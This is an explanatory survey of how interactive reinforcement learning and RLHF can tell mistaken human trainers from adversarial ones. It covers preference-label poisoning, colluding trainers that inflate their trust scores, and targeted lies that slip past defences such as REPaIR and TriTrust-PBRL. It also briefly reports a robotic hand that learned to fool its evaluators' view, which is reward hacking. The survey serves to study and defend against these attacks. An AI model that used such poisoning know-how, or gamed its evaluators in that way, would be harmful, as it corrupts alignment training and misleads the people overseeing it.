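# Telling mistaken human trainers from adversarial ones in interactive reinforcement learning

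## Human trainers, and the ways their feedback can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person called the trainer watches the agent learn and helps it, for instance by marking a move as wrong or suggesting a better one. Good help can make learning much faster. But trainers make mistakes, and a few may have reasons to mislead the agent, which receives false feedback in the same form either way. Most learning methods treat all false feedback as random mistakes.

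### A small grid world

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes the classic test bed, a grid of squares on which the agent loses a point for every step and gains a point for reaching a goal. For example, the grid might have three columns and five rows, with a wall filling the middle column except for a doorway in the third row. The goal is just beyond the doorway, in the right-hand column, and the agent starts somewhere on the left.

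Each square where the agent can stand is a *state*. Up, down, left and right are the *actions*, and the points are the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Apart from the wall and the goal, there are ten squares, and each has exactly one best action.

The agent does not know those moves at the start. For each pair of state and action it keeps an estimate, the *Q-value*, of the total reward it will collect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Consider the square just left of the doorway. Going right costs a point, and the next step, into the goal, earns one, so the true Q-value of "right" is 0. Going up costs a point and coming back costs another, so the Q-value of "up" is −2. A common method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

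Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (the sums above use γ = 1). An agent learning alone has to go through the doorway by chance before any of its Q-values reflect the goal, and a trainer who points to the doorway spares it that search.

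### How a person steps in

The simplest feedback marks the agent's last move as right or wrong, which takes only two buttons. With *action advice*, the trainer names the move to make, and the agent makes it and keeps learning as usual. A trainer can also give a number, which the agent adds to the reward from the environment or, in some methods, uses instead of it. Numbers and right-or-wrong marks both arrive late because the trainer needs time to watch and think, so the agent has to infer which move they were for.

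A trainer's measured accuracy depends partly on the form of feedback the interface asks for. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a trial in which people who advised the agent on which action to take were more accurate than people who judged its past actions. They also helped for longer and more often.

The remaining form is the *preference label*: the trainer sees two stretches of behaviour and states which is better. To learn from such labels the agent needs a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

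P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two stretches. From the square beside the doorway, the direct route totals 0 and the detour by the square above totals −2, so the trainer prefers the direct route with probability σ(2), about 0.88. An honest trainer who fits the model perfectly will therefore still pick the detour about 12 times in 100, and will err more often when the two stretches are closer in value. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks for this kind of learning, multiplies the rewards by a "rationality constant". The trainer picks at random when the constant is zero and almost always picks the better stretch when it is very large.

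The learner uses the formula in reverse to find a *reward model*, a function that scores behaviour, under which the labels it received are as probable as possible. It then trains the agent to score well. Developers tune language models this way and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that setting, the learner often has no goal square or points to learn from, only the labels.

### Mistaken, strategic and adversarial trainers

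A *mistaken trainer* tries to help but is sometimes wrong, either at random or in a pattern. A *strategic trainer* gives false feedback to pull the agent towards their own preferences, without wishing it harm. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give the example of people who misstate their preferences so that a language model will favour their views. In their model, each person has a true reward function but may answer as if they had a different one when that brings the final policy closer to what they want.

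An *adversarial trainer* chooses feedback to make the agent learn something worse or something else. This does not require lying. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) includes an adversarial teacher who gives only true examples, which would pass a check for truth, but always picks the least helpful one available. A naive learner barely improved under this teacher, while a learner designed to account for how the teacher chose examples still learned.

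### Patterns of false feedback

The learner never observes which kind of trainer it has. It has a record of the trainer's answers, and the false ones can follow several patterns.

*Random error* means that every answer has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the question. Lee and colleagues simulated it with a trainer who flips 10 per cent of preference labels. The two prominent algorithms they tested learned fairly efficiently from correct labels but often did badly when labels could be wrong. Repeating each question helps. If a trainer is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 97 per cent of the time.

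*Systematic error* persists when feedback is repeated, because the same cause produces the same mistake. One simulated trainer in B-Pref is short-sighted, and gives an event ten steps before the end of a clip about a third of the weight of an event at the end. In a real case, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes people who judged a robotic hand from flat images. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because they could not tell the two apart, and hiring more people to look at the same images would not have helped.

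A *reversed trainer* is nearly always wrong, but does less damage than one who guesses. If 95 per cent of a trainer's right-or-wrong verdicts are false, the learner can swap them and get feedback that is 95 per cent correct, whereas verdicts that are false half the time give it no information. Reversing action advice is less useful, because knowing that "up" is wrong still leaves three possible moves. A saboteur might answer in reverse, but so might someone who has mixed up the buttons or thinks the agent is supposed to avoid the goal.

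*Targeted corruption* is feedback that is false in chosen places and true everywhere else. Suppose the trainer gives correct advice on nine of the ten squares and false advice only on the square beside the doorway, where the advice is always "up". The correct advice on the square above is "down", so an obedient agent moves back and forth between the two squares forever. Scored once on each square, this trainer is 90 per cent accurate, the same as someone who makes a random mistake one time in ten. Many methods describe a trainer with one such figure, the *consistency* C, which is the probability, assumed or estimated, that a piece of feedback agrees with the optimal action. Here C is 0.9 for both trainers, although only the one with targeted errors keeps the agent from the goal.

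Honest people can leave a record like that too. If a display fault showed a step into the doorway as a collision with the wall, a careful trainer would steer the agent away from that one step. As a less artificial example, *Open Problems* cites evidence that people overlook security holes that AI coding assistants introduce, so their errors are concentrated where an attacker would have put them.

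Finally, feedback can *change over time*. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports experiments in which people's scores depended on the agent's current policy, so the same move could earn a different score early and late in training. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), trainers gradually praise good behaviour less once the agent has learned it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list fatigue as another cause of change, but they also cite a finding that people become more generous when they notice the agent improving. Feedback would also change over time if a person built up a good record in order to exploit it later.

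A pattern of errors does not establish a trainer's intent. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021) groups confusion, poor knowledge, noise and deliberate malice under accuracy, which is reasonable for measuring how much wrong feedback harms an agent's performance but doesn't help identify the cause. Disagreement with other people is also weak evidence of intent. In three language-model projects that *Open Problems* cites, pairs of annotators, or annotators and researchers, agreed on only 63 to 77 per cent of judgements. In a user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants often gave different ratings to behaviours that had earned similar reward, and agents trained on those ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. Some ratings that look wrong when compared with the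 environment's reward probably reflect preferences that the reward leaves out.

### What an attacker wants, knows and can spend

Researchers call it *feedback poisoning* when an attacker alters or supplies feedback so that the learner ends up with either a worse policy or a policy of the attacker's choice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes machine learning attacks that break a system for all its users from those that force particular wrong outputs. In the grid, the first kind of attacker is satisfied if the agent wanders, while the second might want it to stop on a certain square and may need it to behave well everywhere else.

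*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) writes the narrower aim as an optimisation problem over a fixed set of preference labels:

minimise ‖x‖₀ subject to ‖π(x) − π†‖₁ ≤ ε

The vector x has a 1 for each label the attacker flips and a 0 for each label left alone, so ‖x‖₀ is the number of flips. π(x) is the policy that results from training on the altered labels, π† is the attacker's target policy, and ε is the largest distance allowed between them. A second version of the problem limits the attacker to K flips, called the *attack budget*. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies the same question through the reward model, analysing the fewest flips needed to steer it to a chosen target.

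Some flipped preference labels affect training much more than others. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a method that fits a language model's policy directly to preference labels, without a separate reward model. For a simplified class of policies, flipping a label changes that example's contribution to the training update by a fixed amount, proportional to the distance between the two answers in the model's features. An attacker can therefore rank the labels before training starts and flip the ones with the largest effect, while random mistakes can fall on any label. Two data sets with the same number of false labels can thus produce very different policies.

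An attacker's knowledge of the system matters as much as their budget. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the whole system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about how it works, with a range of grey-box attackers in between. Its white-box category includes adaptive attacks, which take the defences into account. Even without access to the code, a trainer in interactive learning can watch the agent act, so they can give false feedback and see whether it works.

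### Why the difference matters, and what could reveal it

Designers have good ways to handle mistaken trainers. They can average feedback to reduce random error and give more weight to careful trainers, as in the Advise algorithm, which assigns each trainer one consistency figure. Instructions and practice can correct some misunderstandings.

An adversarial trainer can learn any of these remedies and adapt to it. If the designer drops every trainer below 80 per cent accuracy, an attacker can stay at 90 per cent and give false feedback only at the doorway. Weighting feedback by the trainer's average accuracy then makes the problem worse. Suppose a learner starts undecided about a move, believes the trainer is right 90 per cent of the time and treats each verdict as independent. After receiving the same false verdict three times, it will assign that verdict a 99.9 per cent probability of being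 true. The 90 per cent estimate is correct on average, but the learner is wrong to apply it to every square.

One response is to stop trying to tell the trainers apart. Yang and colleagues assume a defender who has only the possibly altered data and an upper limit K on the number of flipped labels. Their main defence drops the K labels whose flipping would do the most damage, whether or not they were altered. This bounds the harm, but it discards influential honest labels, and somebody has to supply K. It also doesn't help decide whom to ask next time, which is a large part of the problem in interactive learning, where the same person may return.

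A learner needs more than a trainer's own answers to tell whether that trainer is mistaken or adversarial. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that repeating a question gives an estimate of random variation, but that bias is hard to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward. They suggest comparing the feedback with a reference set labelled in advance. More generally, the learner needs an *anchor*, meaning evidence about the right answer that the trainer being judged does not control, such as reward from the environment, an honest majority of other trainers, or check questions with known answers.

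In the grid, one trip through the doorway would be enough to refute the advice to go up, because the agent would receive a point at the goal. An agent that always obeys never makes that trip. If an agent does make it, it learns that the advice was false, but not yet whether the trainer meant it to be. So for any learner and any trainer, we should ask what evidence outside the trainer's control would differ if the false answers were deliberate.

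## REPaIR: checking feedback against the reward the agent earns

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) introduces REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), an algorithm that compares the trainer's praise and blame with the total reward the agent earned in each episode (one attempt at the task). For example, an agent that has once reached the goal through the doorway has evidence against a trainer who keeps telling it to go up. After each episode, REPaIR decides for each state and action whether to keep, ignore or reverse the feedback. An algorithm such as Advise, which uses a single consistency figure for each trainer, cannot discount a trainer's feedback on one square only.

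### How the trust score works

Let F*(s, a) be the correct feedback for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) the feedback the trainer actually gives. A corruption function, Γ, turns one into the other:

F(s, a) = Γ(F*(s, a))

Γ leaves feedback unchanged for a perfect trainer and flips every sign for a reversed one, but most trainers fall in between. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues describe a person who doesn't know how far a robot arm's joints can bend. They might praise moves towards positions the arm cannot reach and judge all other moves correctly. Targeted corruption fits the same pattern, since Γ allows errors anywhere.

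The agent cannot observe Γ, so REPaIR estimates how to undo it from the *return*, the total reward of an episode. For each pair of state and action it records Rmax(s, a), the highest return of any episode that included the pair. The trust in praise for that action is

t = (Rmax(s, a) − lowest Rmax) / (highest Rmax − lowest Rmax)

where the lowest and highest values are taken over all the pairs on record. The trust in blame is 1 − t. The reasoning is that an action is unlikely to be a disaster if it occurred in one of the best episodes so far.

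Two thresholds turn trust into a decision. REPaIR keeps feedback at or above the upper threshold, reverses it at or below the lower one, and ignores it in between. Suppose the recorded values run from −10 to 100, and the best episode with a certain move earned 90. Praise for the move gets a trust of 100/110, or 0.91, and blame gets 0.09. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.05 and 0.35 for policy shaping, a method that combines the agent's own action probabilities with those that the feedback suggests. REPaIR would therefore keep the praise and ignore the blame. It would reverse the blame only if an episode with that move had earned at least 94.5. The same arithmetic gives the full set of decisions:

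| Best return with the move | Praise | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to −4.5 | reverse | keep |
| −4.5 to 28.5 | ignore | keep |
| 28.5 to 61.5 | keep | keep |
| 61.5 to 94.5 | keep | ignore |
| 94.5 to 100 | keep | reverse |

In the middle row REPaIR accepts whatever the trainer says, so a lie about a move with a middling record gets through.

### Sorting objects and grasping a cup

In the simulation, the agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, and then end the task. It earned 100 points for ending correctly, lost 10 for ending at the wrong time, and lost 1 for every other action. The experimenters chose 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the states at random to receive correct feedback, and ran 30 trials of 100 episodes at each level.

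The experimenters added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two other existing methods. TAMER-P sometimes takes the action with the best predicted feedback, and TAMER-W adds the predicted feedback, with a weight, to the Q-values. Each method has a number that sets how far to trust the trainer. Designers rarely know the right value in advance, so the experimenters tried ten values for each method without REPaIR and compared the results with REPaIR at a fixed 0.8. The table shows how many of the ten values did significantly worse than REPaIR, and then how many did significantly better. The rest did not differ significantly from REPaIR.

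| States with correct feedback | TAMER-P | TAMER-W | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 6 / 3 |

REPaIR helped most when the trainer was wrong in more than half of the states. In those cases it mainly limited the damage, because the reported gains over Q-learning without a trainer begin when the trainer is 60 per cent correct (80 per cent for TAMER-P). A careful attacker would look more like the trainer who was 80 per cent correct. With that trainer, REPaIR with TAMER-P beat none of the ten settings and lost to four. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues still count that result as a success, since they include ties.

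The robot learned to find and grasp a cup by moving its gripper over a 4 by 4 grid. Its trainer was a camera system that praised moves towards the cup. The arm hid the cup completely in a quarter of the positions and partly in another eighth, so the false feedback was unintentionally concentrated in particular places. The reward came from the gripper, which cannot close fully around a cup. A blocked camera does not affect this reward, which makes it a good check on the feedback. Policy shaping earned an average total reward over training of 1788.3 with REPaIR, against 1680.2 without it at a trust setting of 0.8 and 1026.7 at 0.2. With only five runs of each, the differences could easily be chance (p = 0.44).

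### How it would fare against a liar

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues mention that human teachers "may act adversarially", but neither experiment has a trainer who chooses where to lie. The small grid world shows what might happen with such a trainer. Suppose the agent starts in the top left corner and each episode ends after at most 20 steps. The direct route earns −2, and an episode that runs out of steps earns −20. The trainer is truthful everywhere except on the square beside the doorway, where they criticize "right" and praise "up".

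After one direct trip to the goal, "right" has the best return on record, so REPaIR's trust in the blame drops to 0 and it converts the blame into praise. A learner that used a single consistency value of 0.9 for this trainer would have kept treating the blame as correct. REPaIR therefore has an advantage against lies confined to particular states.

The false praise is harder to catch. Suppose the agent once goes up from that square, comes straight back and then reaches the goal, for a return of −4. Trust in praise for "up" is then (−4 + 20) / (−2 + 20), or 0.89, and REPaIR keeps the praise. If the agent goes on to try every move in the left-hand column in an otherwise efficient episode, the lowest value on record rises to −7 and trust falls to 0.6, which still passes under the policy-shaping thresholds. The best return shows only that a move *can* be followed by success, so an attacker could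 give no feedback on "right" and keep praising the detour.

The attacker can also try to prevent the successful trip. As long as every episode earns −20, the trust formula divides zero by zero, so its result is undefined.

The simulation doesn't measure how often such attacks would work, because its errors occurred in random states. REPaIR also assumes that the reward function is correct, and Kessler Faulkner and colleagues cite a proof that an agent with only a corrupted reward to learn from cannot in general recover. REPaIR therefore can't be used for agents that learn from preference labels alone.

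The later paper *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2023) instead judges feedback by the agent's learning curve. In its human study, this modestly raised the share of correct feedback, from 57.5 to 65 per cent, but about a third was still wrong.

In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people interrupt a robot when it is about to fail. The agent estimates a range of possible returns for each move and, while exploring, picks the move whose worst outcomes are least bad. On the grid, this method would count the many bad episodes that followed "up" as well as the one good one. However, the agent loses a point each time it is interrupted, so the trainer can influence the returns, and a hostile trainer could make a good move look bad by interrupting it.

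Even when returns clearly show whether feedback was good, they reveal little about the trainer's motive. In a video-game experiment in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the seemingly harmless advice to go up whenever you are on a ladder made learning much worse. The returns would have been the same if a saboteur had given that advice.

### Consistency, hindsight and hesitation

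Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, adapted REPaIR's idea to action advice and added two other signals. Their algorithm, LUNAA, gives each piece of advice three scores between 0 and 1:

- *Consistency* depends on up to ten recent pieces of advice for the same state. If n out of N were the same as this one, the score is (n/N − 0.5) / 0.5, with a minimum of 0. Eight out of ten gives 0.6.
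- *Retrospective optimality*, or hindsight, is REPaIR's ratio.
- *Behavioural cues* are the trainer's response time and facial movements, which may show that the trainer is unsure.

The trust in that advice is the lowest of the three. The agent rejects advice with a probability of at least one minus the trust, and it trusts its own policy more as training goes on.

Scherf and colleagues came close to testing targeted corruption. In a simulated grid with a goal and some fires, the trainer gave correct advice on every square but one. Using consistency and hindsight together, the agent learned significantly faster than it did alone when the false advice on that square varied. But when the false advice was always "up", the agent learned significantly slower than it did alone, and no faster than with a simple rule that gradually stops trusting all advice. Hindsight only helps after the agent has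 found something better than the advice, which seldom happens when the agent follows the advice.

Adding behavioural cues solved the problem, but in this test the cues were simulated too, and 95 per cent of the false advice came with signs of doubt. When half of the false advice looked confident, learning was again slower than with no trainer.

The researchers then asked 28 people to help a robot sort objects into boxes. In one experiment the objects and boxes were coloured, but nobody told participants that the robot was supposed to sort by weight. Much of their advice about boxes was wrong, and they gave it slightly faster than their advice about simple steps such as grasping (a median of 1.60 seconds against 1.81). In another experiment participants knew that weight mattered but didn't know the cutoffs between light, medium and heavy. They took 2.56 seconds over unfamiliar objects, twice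 as long as over the simple steps. Response time thus seems to show whether people feel unsure rather than whether they are wrong. Facial movements did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice.

A confident liar who always says "up" beside the doorway would be perfectly consistent, and their behavioural cues would look normal if they had decided on the answer beforehand. Scherf and colleagues cite research on detecting lies from behaviour, but as far as we know all of their own participants were trying to help, so they could not measure whether lying slows people down. The remaining signal is hindsight, which is available only if the agent disobeys.

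Honest trainers lose trust when they hesitate or correct themselves, which they may do often. Zhang and colleagues had two operators watch videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second.

Consistency is a particularly risky test when the agent stores advice. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) let an agent reuse old advice in similar situations if enough of the stored examples agree. This filters out scattered mistakes, the only kind made by their simulated trainers, who were right 100 or 90 per cent of the time. But a lie the trainer repeats would pass the filter and spread to similar situations.

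### An adversary among fellow learners

*Peer Learning* (Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023) did include a deliberate adversary, though it was a program. Several agents learn the same task at once, each in its own copy of the environment, and ask one another what to do. One experiment took place in a square room with a goal somewhere on its edge. The adversarial peer always advised moving away from the goal. The agents earned reward only at the goal, so step by step, following this advice looked no worse than following the best advice.

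The agents could still detect the harm from their Q-values. Each agent combined three scores: its own Q-value for the suggested action, a record of how well each peer's advice had worked for it, and a similar record that the whole group shared. To update its record for a peer, an agent used

v ← (1 − α)v + αω, where ω = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward after following the peer's advice, s′ is the state it led to, and a′ is the action the agent would take there. The last term, Q(s, a), is the value of the action the agent would have taken without advice. A step away from the goal leads to a state with a lower value, so ω is low even though r is the same. With these scores, the group learned faster than a single agent despite the adversary.

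This is good evidence that an agent can use returns to detect a peer that always lies. A peer that lied only at one critical point would be a harder test. Derstroff and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the latest suggestion makes up 99 per cent of the record and one good suggestion almost wipes out a bad one. The agent might still catch the lie using its own Q-value, if it had already learned what that part of the room was worth. The scores also measure only how useful advice is. In another experiment, the agents learned to avoid a peer that knew nothing and never improved, just as they had with the adversary.

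Keeping a longer record can make the agent rely too heavily on one trainer. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) had an agent always consult whichever of five simulated trainers had the highest total reward to date. It chose the same one 93 per cent of the time, even though all five had learned to reach the same goal. Mesto and Cruz argue that the trainer who loses the fewest points while the agent is still failing gains an early lead, so it is consulted more and collects more reward. This explanation is incomplete, because another trainer's reward scale had an even smaller penalty for each step. But if an early lead does keep the agent with one trainer, that trainer could give good advice at first and start lying once the agent had stopped consulting the others.

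### Checking advice before following it

REPaIR waits for the end of an episode. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, check each suggestion in advance. The learner keeps a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the value of every action, and follows the advised action a only if

L(s, a) ≥ max U(s, a′) − ε

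where the maximum is over all actions a′ and ε is the loss the designer will tolerate. If the bounds are right, the advised action is at most ε worse than the best one, whoever suggested it and why. The weakness is that a new learner has wide bounds, and so has to reject most advice just when it needs advice most.

Without the check, the learner followed every corrupted suggestion. The check rejected about 53 per cent of them, but also about 35 per cent of the correct ones. When half of the advice was corrupted, switching the check off slightly raised the agent's reward, because the check had been blocking good advice. Rejections are also a poor guide to who is lying, since a corrupted suggestion was only about one and a half times as likely to be rejected as a correct one.

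## Judging several trainers by agreement: trust, ignore or reverse

REPaIR needs a reward from the environment to check feedback against. An agent that has no such reward but has several trainers can compare their feedback and give more trust to those who agree with the rest. It then relies on most of the trainers being honest.

### Earning trust by agreeing

*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) combines good-or-bad verdicts from several trainers into one reward for the agent. The system has no correct verdicts to check them against, so it relies on the assumption that more than half of the trainers do better than chance.

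The system keeps two running totals for each trainer, evidence for and evidence against, and computes

trust = (for + 1) / (for + against + 2)

so a new trainer starts at 0.5. To judge a move, it mixes two calculations. One is a vote weighted by trust. The other is a Bayesian estimate that treats each trainer's trust as the probability that their verdict is right, and it counts for more as evidence builds up. Trainers on the winning side then gain evidence for, and the others gain evidence against. The amount is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers, so a close decision changes trust very little.

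This works well against random mistakes. In a 10 by 10 grid with five simulated trainers who were right 70 per cent of the time on average, the agent got about 90 per cent of the way to the best policy, compared with about 70 per cent for an agent with a single trainer. Guo and colleagues also write that this kind of trust model "can identify malicious users", but they didn't test it on any.

A colluding group could raise its own trust scores. Suppose five new trainers judge the same move, and three of them have agreed to call a bad move good. They win the vote by 60 per cent to 40, which adds 0.2 to the evidence for trusting each colluder and 0.2 to the evidence against trusting each honest trainer. The colluders now have a trust of 0.55 and the honest trainers 0.45, so the colluders win the next vote by a larger margin and gain more evidence in their favour. After five such moves, the colluders'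 trust is 0.77 and the honest trainers' is 0.23, so the Bayesian estimate counts an honest trainer's "bad" as further evidence that the move was good.

Three colluders out of five trainers break the assumption of an honest majority, but a small group in a large pool does not. In one test, each of fifty trainers answered a random tenth of the questions. If trainers could choose their questions, six colluders could all answer the same ones and would usually outnumber the four or so honest trainers there. They could gain trust by answering other questions truthfully. *Multi-Advisor Dynamic Decision Making* (Guo, 2023) also uses trust to decide which advisers are worth paying for an answer, so a group that had inflated its trust might get more questions.

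### Trust that can go below zero

MTIRL compares trainers who judged the same move. With preference labels, each trainer may have seen different pairs of behaviour, so there may be no shared answers to compare. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, get around this with TriTrust-PBRL (the letters stand for preference-based reinforcement learning). It compares each trainer with a single reward model fitted to everyone's labels:

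P(trainer k prefers 1 to 2) = σ(α_k ΔR), where ΔR = R₁ − R₂

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a trust value, α_k, for each trainer. A value of 1 describes the usual honest trainer, and 0 describes one who guesses. At −1, the trainer picks the worse stretch as often as an honest trainer picks the better one. These are reversed trainers, although Hosseini and colleagues call them adversarial, and the learner can use their labels by flipping them.

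Before TriTrust-PBRL, *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used signed trust to rank a fixed list of items. The size of each person's trust value measured their accuracy, and its sign showed whether to believe them. TriTrust-PBRL uses a neural network as the reward, so it can also score behaviour that nobody has labelled.

The learner adjusts the reward and the trust values together to make the labels as probable as possible. The loss L is the negative logarithm of that probability, and its slope with respect to one trainer's trust is

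∂L/∂α_k = Σ [σ(α_k ΔR) − y] ΔR

Here y is 1 if the trainer preferred the first stretch and 0 if they preferred the second, and the sum is over that trainer's labels. Training moves α_k in the direction that lowers the loss, so trust rises when the slope is negative.

In one pair from the small grid world, the direct route beats the detour by 2 points. If a trainer's trust is 0, the model predicts a 50 per cent chance of either answer. If the trainer prefers the direct route, the slope is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, and trust rises. If they prefer the detour, the slope is (0.5 − 0) × 2 = +1, and trust falls below zero if they keep doing so. For a trainer who guesses, these changes cancel on average. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if such a trainer's trust drifts away from zero, the expected update pushes it back.

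Trust in an honest trainer stops rising once the model's predicted probability matches the share of the trainer's labels that are correct. At a trust of 1, the model predicts the direct route with probability 0.88. Each correct label then contributes −0.24 to the slope and each wrong one +1.76, so the contributions cancel when 88 per cent of the labels are correct.

The basic method trained badly, so Hosseini and colleagues changed it in three ways. The first, *max-normalisation*, fixes the scale. If every trust value became ten times larger and every reward ten times smaller, the predictions would stay the same, so the labels cannot determine the scale. The learner therefore uses

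ᾱ_k = tanh(α_k) / max |tanh(α_j)|

where the maximum is over all trainers j. The function tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1, and the division gives at least one trainer a value of exactly 1 or −1. All trainers start with α = 0.01, which the division turns into 1.

The second change gives each label an extra weight, proportional to the absolute value of the trainer's trust, when the learner updates the reward. Trainers who seem to be guessing therefore lose influence faster, while trainers whose labels are reversed keep theirs.

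Third, the learner holds trust fixed while it updates the reward, then holds the reward fixed and leaves out the extra weights while it updates trust. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by giving less weight to trainers whose labels fit badly, without fitting any label better.

The extra weights made a large difference on a simulated walking task with two reliable trainers, two who guessed and one who gave reversed feedback. The full method earned about 950 points, but without the weights it levelled off at about 550. A version using the Dawid–Skene model from crowd labelling, which learns each trainer's probability of being right, reached about 850 before dropping to roughly 700.

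### Why the labels cannot settle the sign

Suppose we negate the whole reward function and all the trust values. Then

(−R₁) − (−R₂) = −ΔR

σ((−α_k)(−ΔR)) = σ(α_k ΔR)

so every label is exactly as probable as before. This is the *sign ambiguity*, and more labels don't help with it. If three trainers favour routes to the goal and a fourth favours routes away from it, perhaps the fourth is reversed. But the labels fit equally well if the agent is supposed to avoid the goal and the other three are reversed. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, when the trainers' comparisons overlap enough, the normalised model leaves only this sign and a harmless constant undetermined. In most of their experiments the comparisons did not overlap at all, so the proof doesn't cover them.

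In practice, the starting point determines the sign of the learned reward. Hosseini and colleagues initially set the reward model to score every stretch zero. The slope for trust contains ΔR, which is then zero, so trust cannot change on the first step. The reward can change, and every label has equal weight because every trainer has a normalised trust of 1. Labels from reversed trainers cancel those from a similar number of reliable trainers, and guesses roughly cancel each other, so the first update follows the larger group. Trust then rises for trainers who agree with this first rough reward and falls for those who don't, which pushes the reward further in the same direction.

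If the reward model instead starts with large random scores, it already scores some behaviour higher before it has learned from any label. The algorithm then trusts whichever trainers happen to agree with those scores, even if they are few.

Jin and colleagues had noticed the same ambiguity. They too start by trusting everyone, and say openly that this assumes most people are trustworthy.

### What happens when the majority is honest, and when it isn't

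Hosseini and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a known reward. Each trainer labelled 256 pairs that no other trainer saw. The table shows how often, in 200 runs, the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one.

| Trainers | Large random starting reward | Zero starting reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
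| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

With three reliable trainers and one reversed, the zero start gave the reliable trainers an average trust of about 0.84 and the reversed one −0.84. With one reliable and three reversed, the signs swapped, so the honest trainer looked like the saboteur. A designer who saw only the labels and trust values could not have noticed the mistake. The 62.5 per cent in the other column is no real protection, because it comes from a start that often overrides honest majorities too. The starting scores don't have to be exactly zero. With random scores about as large as an ordinary neural network starts with, the success rate for mixes with a reliable majority was still at least 92 per cent.

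The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixes of ten trainers. With a zero start, the learner found the right reward about 99 per cent of the time when reliable trainers outnumbered reversed ones. It did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal, and learned the opposite reward when reversed trainers outnumbered reliable ones. Trainers who guessed made little difference, except that large numbers of them made the results less clear-cut when the other two groups were nearly equal in size. The requirement that reliable trainers outnumber reversed ones, called the *reliable-majority condition*, is easier to meet than MTIRL's assumption. Four reliable trainers should be enough against one reversed trainer and five who guess, even though most of the ten are unreliable.

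The next tests compared TriTrust-PBRL with three other methods on simulated robots and bodies. The agents learned from labels alone, and the true reward was used only to simulate the trainers and score the results. PEBBLE, on which TriTrust-PBRL builds, treats all labels alike. RIME discards or flips individual labels that disagree strongly with the current reward model, and MCP blends labelled examples so that each false label does less damage.

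With three reliable trainers and one reversed, TriTrust-PBRL did best:

- On a sweeping task for a robot arm, from the MetaWorld benchmark, it succeeded about 85 per cent of the time. RIME managed roughly half that rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. An agent trained on the true reward reached 100 per cent.
- On MetaWorld's door-opening task it kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply.
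- On a running task from DMControl, a set of simulated bodies, it earned about 800 points. The best rival, RIME, earned at most 570.

The gaps were smaller when the fourth trainer guessed. As Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge, neither RIME nor MCP is designed for a trainer who reverses everything, so these results mainly show the value of tracking who gave each label.

The walking task allowed a direct comparison between a reversed trainer and one who guessed. With 500 labels from two reliable trainers and three who guessed, the agent earned 263 points. When a reversed trainer replaced one of the guessers, the agent earned 533. The gain averaged only 98 points over four such comparisons, one of which showed no gain, and the difference had disappeared by 3,000 labels. With only five runs per mix, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is what we would expect.

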